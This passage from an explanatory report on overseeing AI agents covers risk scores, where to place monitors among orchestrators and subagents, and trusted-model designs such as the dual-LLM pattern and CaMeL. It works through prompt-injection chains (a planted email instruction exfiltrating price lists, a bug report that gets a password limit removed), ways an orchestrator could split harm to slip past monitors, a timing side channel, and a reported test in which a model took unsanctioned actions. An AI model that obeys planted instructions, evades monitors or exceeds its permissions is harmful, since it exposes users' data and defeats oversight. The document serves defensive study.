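I is the greatest harm a wrong output could cause, scored from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, scored from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, capped at 20. The weights are 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading external sources, 2.5 for making changes that people can reverse, and 5 for making irreversible ones. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the top tier, and those that score below 15.2 are in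 the lowest.

For the email agent, the company might choose an impact of 6, because a leak could lose it a large customer. It might choose an autonomy of 4, which means that the agent refers exceptions to a person but nobody reviews its routine actions. Its tools for reading, drafting and sending add up to 0.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 8. The score is therefore:

R = 0.6 × (6 × 4) + 0.4 × 8 = 17.6

This score puts the agent in the middle tier, far below the 35.2 that Narayanan and Nagaraj give an agent that executes trades. But the result depends heavily on judgement. If the manager read a log of the agent's actions every day, its autonomy would be 3, which would lower its score to 14.0 and put it in the lowest tier. Removing the agent's ability to send email would lower the score by only 2 points, to 15.6, and the agent would stay in the middle tier unless the company also lowered the impact.

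The cap on T stops a long list of harmless tools from inflating the score. One agent in the paper has 60 read-only tools and scores only 9.2. However, human approval lowers the score a lot. If a person approves every action, the score cannot exceed 14.0, which is in the lowest tier, even with the highest impact and any number of irreversible tools. Yet people often approve dangerous actions carelessly, and approval doesn't make an action reversible, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* points out.

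A different agent rating puts the email agent in the top tier. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its reach, its memory and whether people can reverse its actions. An agent is in the top tier if it scores a 3 on any dimension or has level 5 autonomy. The email agent gets a 3 for reversibility because nobody can unsend its messages.

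This rule keeps an average from hiding one serious danger. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s would average only 1.17. But almost any agent that can contact outsiders ends up in the top tier, so the rating does little to help a company choose among those agents.

### Rating each action

Surapani and colleagues would instead divide the agent's actions into three tiers. Low-risk reads need only a narrow credential and a log entry. Medium-risk operations also need a check by the server or gateway that controls the resource. High-risk actions include messages to outsiders, payments, deletions, software releases and changes to permissions. They need fresh approval from the person whose authority the agent is using.

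Rating actions can make much better use of a reviewer's time. Suppose the company reviews a random 10% of the email agent's 270 daily steps. On average, 24 of those 27 reviews would go to opened messages and drafts, and only two to emails sent outside the company. With the same 27 reviews, the company could check all 20 outside emails and seven other steps.

The next table compares the two approaches step by step, assuming the company responds to the agent's middle-tier rating by running the same automated check on every step.

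| Step | Same check on every step | Three action tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a contact | Over-monitored | About right: log entry only |
| Open a stranger's email | About right | Under-monitored: log entry only |
| Search old mail for prices | About right | Under-monitored if a stranger's email prompted the search |
| Draft a reply | Over-monitored | Slightly over-monitored: automated check |
| Tell a regular customer that Thursday is fine | About right | Over-monitored: needs approval |
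| Send a price list to a new outside address | Under-monitored | About right: needs approval |

The action tiers work better at both ends of the scale, such as looking up a contact or sending out a price list, but worse for actions whose risk depends on the circumstances. If the manager has to approve 20 outside emails a day and most are as harmless as the one about Thursday, she may stop reading them.

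Reads also differ in ways a single tier doesn't capture. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) treats an email agent's reads of contacts and drafts as trusted, because the email program manages these itself, but treats reads of incoming messages and attachments as untrusted, because a stranger may have written them.

Surapani and colleagues allow for finer ratings. They suggest that an email tool distinguish between internal and external recipients, and between recipients the user approved and recipients the agent inferred. They would also score each call by the sensitivity of the data, the chain of delegation behind the call, any unusual behaviour and any influence from untrusted content. A low score could not override a fixed prohibition, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company without approval.

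### How harmless actions combine

Suppose a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to collect recent price lists and send them to an address. The agent opens the message, searches old mail, drafts a reply and sends it. It takes each of these steps every day, usually without harm. Here the harm comes from the sequence, which lets a stranger control what happens to the company's private data.

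*AgentRedBench* (2026) describes the same pattern across different services. An agent might read a hostile message in a chat program and then do the damage in a customer database. A monitor that examined only one of the services could easily miss the connection.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for preventing such sequences. Until researchers can reliably detect planted instructions, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

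- It can process untrusted content.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The rule builds on the software developer Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which warns about combining private data, untrusted content and external communication.

Meta's own example is also an email agent, and its developers can make it comply by removing any one of the three properties. They can let it read only messages from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment without private data. They can also let it send email only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties in the same session should not work autonomously and needs human approval or some other reliable check.

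An agent's configuration can also change partway through a session. It might start with internet access and no private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems.

The rule can catch dangers that an autonomy scale would miss. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes Copilot's autonomy in this case as "assistant", the lowest of its four labels, because the user had started the interaction. A company that monitored agents by autonomy alone would have watched Copilot least.

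It can also be hard to tell which actions communicate with the outside world. Meta recommends that an AI travel agent not visit web addresses it has constructed itself, probably because an agent can write private data into an address and so reveal it to whoever runs the website. An action rating that classed every page visit as a low-risk read would miss the leak.

Add-ons are another source of untrusted content. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that a security company's first audit of the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent found that 341 of 2,857 add-ons, about 12%, were malicious.

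The rule has weaknesses as a measure of risk. It gives a yes or no answer, so an email agent for a hobby club and one for a law firm get the same result. Some pairs of properties are also dangerous without the third. An agent that reads untrusted web pages and can post online could harass people on a stranger's instructions, even if it has no access to private data.

Combinations can also cause harm without an attacker. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists errors that compound over many steps among the causes of harmful actions, and Meta says its rule does not sufficiently protect against an agent's mistakes. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer relationships that no single source reveals.

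The scale should therefore rate each action together with what the agent has already read in the session. Surapani and colleagues recommend that an agent which has read untrusted content get new authorisation before it writes or sends anything. The sales manager could use a narrower rule. An outside email would need her approval if it contained information from old mail or went to an address that first appeared in a stranger's message. Other replies would get only an automated check. If four of the 20 outside emails met either condition, she could read those four carefully instead of skimming all 20.

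To apply this rule, the monitor has to trace where the content of a reply came from. This is easy if the agent copies a price list word for word, but much harder if it summarises the list or stores it in memory and uses it a week later. Surapani and colleagues list this kind of tracking as an open research problem. When the monitor cannot trace the source, it should request approval.

A rating of the whole agent is still useful for decisions that a company can't make one action at a time, such as how thoroughly to test the agent before using it. Narayanan and Nagaraj require at least 500 recorded reasoning samples to establish normal behaviour for a top-tier agent, compared with 50 for a lowest-tier agent. They also check for unauthorised changes to a top-tier agent's instructions every time it runs, but weekly for a lowest-tier agent.

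### Capability as a third measure

If the company gives the email agent a more capable model, the agent's impact, autonomy and tools stay the same, so it still scores 17.6, and each of its actions stays in the same tier. But the new model may be able to do more with the same inbox, for example by using a password-reset message to get into the accounting system.

Developers can hold a very capable agent to a low level of autonomy, so one scale may not cover both capability and autonomy. However, some researchers expect the two to rise together. *Defining AI Agents* describes a classification in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as models become more general.

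Capability is hard to reduce to a single number. Feng and colleagues list benchmarks that include 369 everyday computer tasks, 175 tasks from a simulated company and 120 tasks in scientific discovery. A model may improve greatly on one and hardly at all on another. Even high scores on all three would be weak evidence about whether the model could find and misuse a password in someone's inbox.

A capable model doesn't necessarily have bad intentions. In AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did with the same internet access. The gap may reflect how their developers trained them as much as what they can do. And a fairly weak model with no harmful aims can still leak a price list by obeying a planted instruction.

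A change in an agent's capability is therefore better treated as a reason to review its ratings than as a rating itself. Narayanan and Nagaraj suspend an agent when its provider releases a new version of the underlying model, and let it resume only after it passes its tests again.

Before installing a new model, the sales company could run such a test by planting a fake password-reset message in a copy of the mailbox and seeing whether the agent uses it during an unrelated task. If it does, the company should monitor that model's searches of old mail more closely, even though the permission hasn't changed. If it doesn't, the company still won't know whether the agent would misuse other things it finds.

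### Judged scores and real incidents

None of these schemes comes with evidence that higher-rated agents or actions cause more harm in practice. Their designers mostly assigned the values by judgement.

Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure autonomy but report no results from it. An evaluator would first run an agent without help from a user, then increase the user's involvement until the agent succeeded often enough. This would partly measure capability, since an incompetent agent that never consults anyone would also fail without help.

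For the Recursive Governance score, the manager of the relevant business area chooses the impact value and a senior risk officer confirms it. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their system only in a simulation with 17 invented agents. They made one agent fail and checked that the system blocked the agents that depended on it. This tested how the system responds to a failure, but not whether agents with high scores fail more often or do more damage.

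Liu and colleagues illustrate their framework with an example. Surapani and colleagues apply their broader security requirements to three possible systems but offer no incident data. Meta's examples are hypothetical. Its rule still has a clearer rationale than the numerical scores, because removing one of the three properties breaks a specific attack chain.

Kumar and colleagues collected 487 public records of agent-related events. In 336 of them, a generative AI system itself acted, and the share of these with real harm rises steeply with autonomy. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, may explain why.

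| Autonomy | Records | Records with real harm | Records from security disclosures or research demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 92% |
| Needs approval | 25 | 8% | 92% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 69% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 44% |

Researchers who report a weakness usually show that harm is possible without causing any. Such reports make up most of the records about assistants but fewer than half of those about fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted for this difference across the full registry, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear upward trend. The adjusted figures are unreliable too, because the registry contains very few real-world failures of agents that need approval.

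We also cannot use the registry to estimate how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents of each kind ran without an incident. It is even less useful for testing the other scales, because the agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487 records and too few sources report whether the damage was reversible. Organisations that publish incident reports could help by stating what the agent had permission to do, which action caused the harm and what the agent had read beforehand.

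*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company can use its own logs to estimate what a new safeguard would have done in past runs. Suppose the sales company wants to stop the email agent whenever a monitor gives an action a risk score above 0.94. It applies this rule to the logged runs. If no action in a run scored above 0.94, the rule would have changed nothing, so the company can use the logged outcome. If one did, the company counts the task as unfinished and includes any harm that happened before that point.

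The estimate is harder if the safeguard refuses an action but lets the agent try something else. The company cannot tell from old logs what the agent would have tried, so it has to restart the agent from a saved copy of its state just before the refusal. In an experiment with agents that ran computer commands, Zhao and colleagues found that a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether to accept either of two such safeguards. Rerunning only the blocked cases led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent.

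The method depends on what the company records. If a log shows that a run caused harm but not when, nobody can tell whether the safeguard would have stopped it in time. In the experiments, leaving out the timing raised the highest level of harm that Zhao and colleagues could not rule out, by as much as 2.5 times. The method also assumes that knowing about the new safeguard doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

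For the email agent, the company would need to record when each harmful action happened and save the agent's state before any step that a new rule might block. It could then compare an agent rating with an action rating on the same past runs, measuring how much harm each would have prevented and how many harmless emails each would have delayed.

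## Where to place monitors among an orchestrator and its subagents

When a company has only one email agent, a single trajectory contains everything the agent did. With several agents, a harmful decision and the action that carries it out may be in different trajectories. In the software team, for example, the orchestrator decides what every subagent does but cannot release anything itself. The release subagent makes few decisions, but it can change what every customer uses.

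Some people would monitor the orchestrator because it shapes every later step. Others would monitor the subagents because they take the actions that cause harm. A team can also monitor the messages in which agents hand work to one another.

### One bad instruction, step by step

Suppose an outsider files a bug report about the login page and adds that the fix must also remove the limit on password attempts. Without that limit, an attacker could try millions of passwords. The reading subagent presents the demand as a finding in its summary. The orchestrator adds "remove attempt limit" to its plan and tells the coding subagent to do it, without mentioning where the idea came from. The coding subagent deletes three lines. The release subagent ships the new version, and the orchestrator tells the engineer that it has fixed the login page.

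The team could have caught the problem at four points.

| Monitoring point | What the monitor would examine | Why it might miss the problem | Whether it could prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Four planned steps, one of which removes the limit | A vaguer plan, such as "make the changes customers need", would hide the step | Yes, before any work starts |
| Delegation message | The order to delete the limit | The order looks reasonable to a monitor that lacks the engineer's request | Yes, before the edit |
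| Tool call | The three deleted lines, and later a release command | The orchestrator ordered the edit, and the release command contains only a version number | Yes, if the monitor can block |
| Combined result | Every change in the new version | Three lines are easy to overlook among hundreds | Only if the release waits for the check |

At all four points, the monitor needs the engineer's original request, which was to repair the page and did not mention password attempts. But this context tends to get lost as agents pass the task on. Surapani and colleagues describe how an orchestrator may summarise the user's task and give a subagent only part of it. The subagent may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user.

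Some monitors work with almost no context. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes one that judges each message and tool call separately. A small model, GPT-5 Nano, gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and by default the system blocks those that score 0.5 or more. The model's input doesn't include what happened earlier or which agent acted. It might give a high score to the deletion of a password limit, but it couldn't determine whether an engineer had asked for the deletion.

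In Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic, the same classifier checks the tool calls of the main agent and its subagents, and further checks cover the handoffs between them. InfoQ (2026) describes the check on delegation as a test of whether the assigned task matches what the user wants. It can block the delegation, so it could have stopped the order to the coding subagent. The check when the subagent returns its results can only warn, and by then the subagent has already acted.

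### The orchestrator as a single point of failure

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which one organisation controls all the agents. It describes a central orchestrator as "a single point of control" whose limitations can become "system-wide bottlenecks". If the orchestrator divides the task badly or chooses the wrong specialist, the subagents usually can't correct the mistake because they don't see the whole task. The paper also advises organisations to look for single points of failure, which are functions that only one agent can perform. Planning is such a function when the orchestrator does all of it.

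An orchestrator can also cause harm without giving any subagent a suspicious order. For example, it could ask the coding subagent to make the login page read its limit on login attempts from a settings file, which is ordinary good practice. It could then ask the release subagent to ship the page with the standard settings file. That file contains no limit, so the released page would no longer limit attempts.

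*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that a monitor that reads each subagent's trajectory separately will miss harm that an orchestrator has divided among them. The orchestrator's trajectory contains every order it sent, which makes it "the natural place to watch". This is the best argument for monitoring the orchestrator, though it is based on reasoning about how such systems work, not on a test.

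The orchestrator's trajectory is also incomplete. If the coding subagent removed the limit on its own initiative and reported only that the tests had passed, a monitor on the orchestrator would find nothing suspicious in the instruction or the reply.

Serious failures can start with a specialist subagent too. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A purchasing agent orders materials for the larger number, a planning agent books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves trucks. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions. A monitor on the first handoff could have compared the forecast with past orders and flagged the tenfold jump.

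Monitoring the messages between agents can also catch privacy leaks. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent with access to personnel records may pass details to an agent in another department while both do their jobs correctly. Each agent could have the right permissions, and the leak would appear only in the message between them.

A company can't always monitor every agent in a chain of delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that if a company's agent hires a second company's agent, which then hires a third company's, the first company may have no contract with the third and so no right to monitor its agent. The paper proposes that the second agent monitor the third and vouch for the result, while an independent party certifies the second agent's monitoring. The first company would then depend heavily on that certificate, since the second agent has an incentive to report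 that its subcontractor behaved well.

### How permissions should shrink

A bad instruction does less damage if authority narrows each time one agent hands work to another, as Bhushan recommends.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) turns this into a test that a system can run at every delegation. The subagent's proposed permissions must be no broader than the orchestrator's in their purpose, the kinds of data they cover, the operations they allow or the places the data may go. The number of further delegations allowed must also fall each time, which prevents endless chains.

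In the paper's example, an orchestrator is allowed to summarise a confidential contract and send the summary to the user or elsewhere inside the company. It creates a subagent to format the summary. The subagent is allowed to transform the text and send it to the user, but it cannot read other contracts or delegate further. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the delegation before the subagent receives anything.

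*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) applies the same idea to time and money. A subagent's permissions must expire no later than the orchestrator's, and its budget cannot exceed what the orchestrator has left. Multiple subagents also need a shared limit. If an orchestrator has $100 left and gives three subagents $100 each, every grant is within the limit, but together they could spend $300. The system also has to check and update the balance in one indivisible step so that two subagents can't claim the same money at once.

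*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves by induction that, under certain conditions, these rules prevent delegation from increasing authority. Each delegation passes on a subset of the previous capabilities and keeps at least the same obligations, so no agent in the chain can end up with more authority than the original grant gave, however long the chain is.

The conditions are demanding. Something outside the agents must verify the credential at every step. The credential must list what the agent may do, because a general label such as "login maintenance" could cover more than anyone intended. Shared budgets must also work as described above. Speed seems to be a smaller obstacle, since the paper cites a report in which a system called cA2A checked 5,400 generated delegation chains at about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

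### How permissions accumulate instead

*Bounded Agents* (2026) argues that existing standards for acting on a user's behalf can record that a user authorised an orchestrator, which called a subagent, but don't calculate a narrower set of permissions at each step. Each subagent can therefore keep the user's full authority. For example, a subagent whose only job is to summarise bug reports could inherit permission to edit the code. An investigator could later see who had called it, but the record would not have prevented an edit.

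Dangerous combinations of permissions can also arise across subagents. If one can read customer records and another can post on a public website, an orchestrator that directs both can publish the records. *Bounded Agents* notes that the existing standards don't restrict such combinations or take account of what an agent has already done. A team should therefore base the level of monitoring for an orchestrator on everything its subagents can do together.

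*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that checking authorisation at each action is especially important after a handoff, a delay or a retry. It also warns that subagents may keep running after someone stops the agent that launched them. A monitor placed only on the orchestrator would then show that work had ended while the coding subagent was still editing files. The stop signal has to reach every subagent. *AOS* adds that a disconnected subagent may not receive it immediately, so the system should set a maximum delay.

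Warnings also need to travel along the chain. Under *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security event early in a workflow can restrict later requests, and a later one can trigger a review of the work that led to it. If a monitor on the reading subagent found the planted demand, the system could hold any release that relied on that bug report. If the release subagent behaved suspiciously, the system could recheck the orchestrator's plan.

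Surapani and colleagues caution that the case for narrowing authority at every step rests on a few early sources and is not yet a consensus. The reasoning is sound, but little evidence shows how often these controls would prevent harm in ordinary use.

### Choosing monitoring points by how errors spread

A method from October 2026 estimates which outputs are most worth monitoring. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, borrow a model from manufacturing, where engineers study how a flaw from one machine carries through to later ones. They treat a run as a series of stages, such as finding information, analysing it and writing an answer. Two equations describe each stage k:

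x_k = F x_(k−1) + B u_k + H z_k + w_k

y_k = C x_k + v_k

Here x_k is the hidden state of the work, including any errors. F describes how much of the previous stage's state carries over. The stage receives the instruction u_k, and B describes its effect. H describes how a new error, z_k, enters the work. A monitor observes only the output y_k, which C connects to the hidden state. The remaining terms, w_k and v_k, are random variation.

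The paper illustrates this with a question about which two Southeast Asian capitals are furthest apart. Suppose a web-search agent returns the wrong pair. The error starts at 1 in the retrieved facts, 0.3 in the reasoning and 0.2 in the checking. After the next stage, it falls to 0.9 in the facts but grows to 0.45 in the reasoning and 0.32 in the checking, even though no agent has made a new mistake.

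Modeling an orchestrator requires an extra term, G x_0, where x_0 represents its initial plan. An error by one subagent must pass from stage to stage, while an error in the plan can affect every stage directly. The two errors therefore leave different patterns across the stages, even if they lead to the same wrong answer.

To choose monitoring points, the method looks for outputs that reveal different errors. With a budget of b outputs, it picks the set S that gives the largest value of:

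log det(sum of I_k over S + ηI)

I_k measures how much output k reveals about each possible source of error, compared with normal variation. I is the identity matrix, and η is a constant that keeps the calculation stable (0.000001 in the experiments).

Suppose there are two possible sources of error and the team can monitor two of three outputs. Outputs A and B each provide 4 units of information about the first source and none about the second. C provides 1 unit about the second source and none about the first. The determinant is about 8 × 0.000001, or 0.000008, for A and B together, and about 4 × 1, or 4, for A and C. The method chooses A and C, although C provides less information than B, because B only provides information about the source that A already covers.

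Zhang and colleagues tested the model on three sets of recorded runs. The accuracy figures are for the model with access to all outputs.

| System | Recorded runs | Accuracy | Effect of monitoring less |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, one agent that makes a series of tool calls | 164 | Found the faulty step in 37.5% of failures | Accuracy suffered, so broader coverage helped |
| Magentic-One, an orchestrator with specialist subagents | 94 | Found the faulty step in 39.3% of failures | 10% of stages gave the same accuracy as all of them |
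| AEGIS, a network of five agents | 156 in the final test | Named exactly the right faulty agents in 46.8% of runs | Ignoring either of two agents improved accuracy |

The Magentic-One result suggests that a team can monitor an orchestrated system at very few points without losing much accuracy. In most runs, 10% of stages probably amounts to only one or two outputs. But the model still missed the faulty step in about 60% of failures. It did better than GPT-5.5, which found the step in 31.5% of cases after reading the whole trajectory, and better than random guessing, which found it in 13.6%. A small set of monitors that matches this accuracy may save money, but it is still a poor safeguard.

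In Magentic-One, accuracy fell most when Zhang and colleagues hid the outputs of WebSurfer, the subagent that searches the web. This is a reason to monitor subagents that bring in outside information. It doesn't show that WebSurfer needs more attention than the orchestrator, because the model still received the orchestrator's instructions as inputs.

Instructions also had less influence on stages further away. In Magentic-One, the instruction just before a faulty stage had an average influence of 0.40 on it, while one four stages earlier had 0.13. A monitor that checks instructions should therefore work close to the step that could cause harm. The initial plan is an exception because it can affect every stage directly.

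The method has a limited role in safety. It diagnoses errors after a run has finished, so it can't block anything, and it gives a typing error and a data leak the same weight. It learns what normal outputs look like from earlier fault-free runs. An agent deliberately causing harm could try to make its outputs look normal, which the experiments did not test.

### What a hidden orchestrator keeps private

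Subagents and users often don't know that an orchestrator exists. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested whether this changes how agents behave. Each of the 365 runs used a group of five agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the group had a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or neither. The hidden orchestrator's edits reached the other agents as messages that "team policy" had changed. Half of the conditions also gave the agents long ethical instructions.

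In 180 runs, the agents discussed a coercive situation in which an automated system made increasingly disturbing demands of people living together. In the other 185, they reviewed a software specification. An agent could speak to the group, whisper to particular agents or write a monologue that only the researcher could read.

The table shows the share of actions that were private monologue in the discussions with long ethical instructions.

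| Group | Leader or orchestrator | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| Hidden orchestrator | 43.7% | 11.2% |
| No leader | None | 6.1% |

In the same runs, the hidden orchestrator and its workers differed by 3.56 standard deviations, an extremely large gap. The workers' increase over leaderless groups was much smaller, at 0.50. Fukui interprets the orchestrator's behaviour as dissociation, a withdrawal into private thought.

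A simpler explanation is that the hidden orchestrator had little reason to speak publicly because, according to its instructions, the other agents could not directly see its statements. Visible leaders also used monologue about four times as often as their workers, almost the same ratio as in the hidden groups.

The agents' task performance did not change. Regardless of how the group was structured, it found at least one of the three planted errors in all 125 reviews of a specification that contained them. A monitor that examined only the finished review would have found no difference between the groups. But the test was too easy to reveal a small decline. The scoring was also lenient, because it searched for keywords, and all 60 reviews of a specification without planted errors contained some too.

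The experiment is also limited because almost all its evidence comes from one model. In a small pilot, Llama 3.3 70B's rate of finding errors fell from 89% to 11% over three rounds, so the stable performance may not extend to weaker models. The study measures the agents' supposed internal states by counting words and actions, not by reading the model's internal signals. Fukui registered the study on 15 March 2026, after the discussions had finished and while the reviews were running, but before analysing any results. The registered plan did not include the comparison between the orchestrator and its workers.

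The discussions and reviews were also separate tasks, so the experiment cannot show whether an orchestrator that wrote more privately did worse work. The results are a modest reason to let monitors read an orchestrator's private text, but they are not evidence that a large amount of private text predicts harm.

### When each monitoring point is the better choice

The orchestrator is the best place to monitor if the main danger is a harmful plan that the subagents carry out in harmless-looking pieces. A monitor there can compare all the orders with the original request. It can also examine how the orchestrator assigns work, which is useful because the identity a subagent displays can sway delegation, as Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. The main drawback is that watching a strong orchestrator closely is expensive.

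Subagents deserve closer monitoring if they handle untrusted content or can take irreversible actions. WebSurfer's importance in the AgentSoV tests supports the first criterion. The second matters because a check on the tool call is the last chance to stop a harmful action, whichever agent caused it.

The links between the orchestrator and its subagents are the best place for monitors if context tends to get lost at handoffs or if data crosses between departments. There may also be less to check there, since an orchestrator might send three instructions that lead to hundreds of tool calls.

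A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on where harm begins. Suppose a check on delegation messages catches 80% of the harm that begins with the orchestrator's orders, but none that a subagent begins by itself. A check on tool calls catches 80% of the harm that subagents begin, but only 40% of the harm that the orchestrator ordered, because those actions look authorised. If the orchestrator is responsible for a share q of the harm, the two checks are equally good when:

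0.8q = 0.4q + 0.8(1 − q)

This gives q = 2/3, so the check on delegation messages is better only if more than two-thirds of the harm begins with the orchestrator. If the tool-call monitor also receives the original request and catches 60% of the harm that begins with the orchestrator, the threshold rises to 80%. Giving a monitor better context can therefore matter as much as moving it.

Using both checks helps most if they miss different things. With the original numbers, they would together miss 12% of the harm the orchestrator ordered if their misses were independent. If the tool-call check caught only cases that the first check had already caught, they would still miss 20%.

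If the software team could run only one check, it should probably put it on the release command and give the monitor the engineer's request and every change in the new version. The monitor would then see all the changes together at the last chance to block them, and it could catch the missing password limit whether the orchestrator, the coding subagent or a stranger's bug report was responsible. It would not catch harm that happens before a release, so if the coding subagent can send data outside the company while it works, those calls need their own check.

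## Whether a weaker trusted model can watch a stronger one

A check on the release command only helps if the monitor can tell a safe release from a harmful one. That is difficult if the software team's agents run on the strongest model available, because any other model the team could use as a monitor is weaker. Many proposals give the job to a "trusted" model, but the word has two senses. Security engineers trust a model with privileges if no outsider's text can reach it, while researchers who worry about deception trust a model if they think it is unlikely to deceive its operators.

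A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A very capable model may have goals its operators don't want even if it never reads a stranger's email, while an honest but simple model may obey the first planted instruction it reads.

### Keeping a privileged model away from untrusted text

The sales manager's email agent reads strangers' messages and can send email, so a stranger could take control of it by planting an instruction in a message. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting such an agent into two models. The privileged model receives the manager's requests and can use tools, but it never reads incoming messages. The quarantined model reads the messages but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software rather than an AI model, passes work between them.

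If the manager asks for a summary of her latest email, the design works like this:

1. The privileged model writes a command to fetch the email and store it under the name VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and tells the privileged model only that VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model orders a summary of VAR1. The controller inserts the real text and sends the order to the quarantined model.
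4. The controller stores the summary as VAR2, again without showing it to the privileged model.
5. The privileged model orders the controller to display VAR2, and the manager reads the summary.

If the email contains an instruction to forward all her mail to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't forward anything. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer back to the privileged model only if software can verify it, for example by checking that it is one category from a fixed list.

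Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and any mistake that lets outside text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The manager could also paste a hostile message into her own request.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a further flaw, found by researchers at Google DeepMind. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The privileged model plans the right steps and leaves the quarantined model to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the plan exactly but sends the document to the attacker.

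DeepMind's answer was CaMeL (2025), short for "capabilities for machine learning". The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, and tracks which values are derived from others. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

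In Bob's case, the address comes from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. The policy lets the agent send email only to trusted recipients. If the user's policies already approve the address, the email goes out. Otherwise, the system can ask the user.

In CaMeL, the trusted model does the planning. It has to be the stronger of the two, because writing the program is harder than extracting an address. An interpreter applies fixed rules, so neither model has to monitor the other or recognise an attack.

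### How useful the separated agents are

CaMeL's security results are excellent, but reports of how many tasks it completes differ widely. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that it completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. They work for a security company and were proposing additions to CaMeL. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested it on the same benchmark with the model Gemini-2.5-Flash and found a much lower rate.

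| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

Hu and colleagues let CaMeL's planner try three times instead of the usual ten. They attribute only about four percentage points of the difference from 67% to this change, so most of the difference must have another cause, perhaps the choice of model.

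A plan written in advance works poorly for some tasks. When an agent repairs software, the bug report is untrusted text, and each test result may change what the agent should do next. Hu and colleagues tested a strict separation, in which the quarantined agent could send nothing to the privileged one, on 232 repairs. This setup completed none of the repairs, while an undefended agent completed 61.2%.

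Their own design, Twin Agent, relaxes the separation. One agent reads the untrusted text and sends the privileged agent hints of at most 100 characters on the repair tasks, or 200 on AgentDojo. A detector checks each hint for planted instructions. Twin Agent completed 62.5% of the repairs, and none of the standard attacks succeeded, but an attack the researchers designed specifically for it worked in 11 of the 232 repairs. The design is secure only while short attacks on strong models remain difficult, which nobody can guarantee.

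The loss of usefulness is hard to avoid because many legitimate tasks depend on data from outsiders. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent has to use an account number that somebody else supplied. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built an agent that writes its whole plan before it runs any tool, then rejects plans in which untrusted data would control a sensitive action. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but the rule cut the share of completed tasks from 53% to 29%.

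A person can recover some of these tasks by approving exceptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes agents that need human approval only for tool calls that fail a policy check. Tracking the data this way reduced the approvals needed without reducing the number of tasks completed.

These defences protect a well-intentioned model from malicious instructions in the text it reads. *SPA* explicitly excludes failures of the model's own alignment. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that, for a defined class of planted instructions, a system can prevent the leaks they would cause by removing the tools they could misuse when it first reads untrusted content and never restoring them. The proof does not cover an untrusted planner. CaMeL's policies would still apply to a planning model with bad intentions, but the model could write a harmful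 plan using only steps that the policies permit.

### A monitor that is too weak or too similar

A model is "trusted" in the second sense if its operators think it is unlikely to deceive them. Such a model may review the work of a stronger, untrusted one. "Untrusted" means that the operators do not rely on the stronger model's honesty, though it may be honest.

A weaker monitor, even an honest one, may not understand what it reviews. For example, a coding subagent might change how the login page checks a secret code, so that the page takes slightly longer to reject a wrong guess when more of it is correct. An attacker who measured the delays could work out the code piece by piece. A weak monitor might see only tidy code that passes its tests, even if it would easily notice a deleted limit on password attempts.

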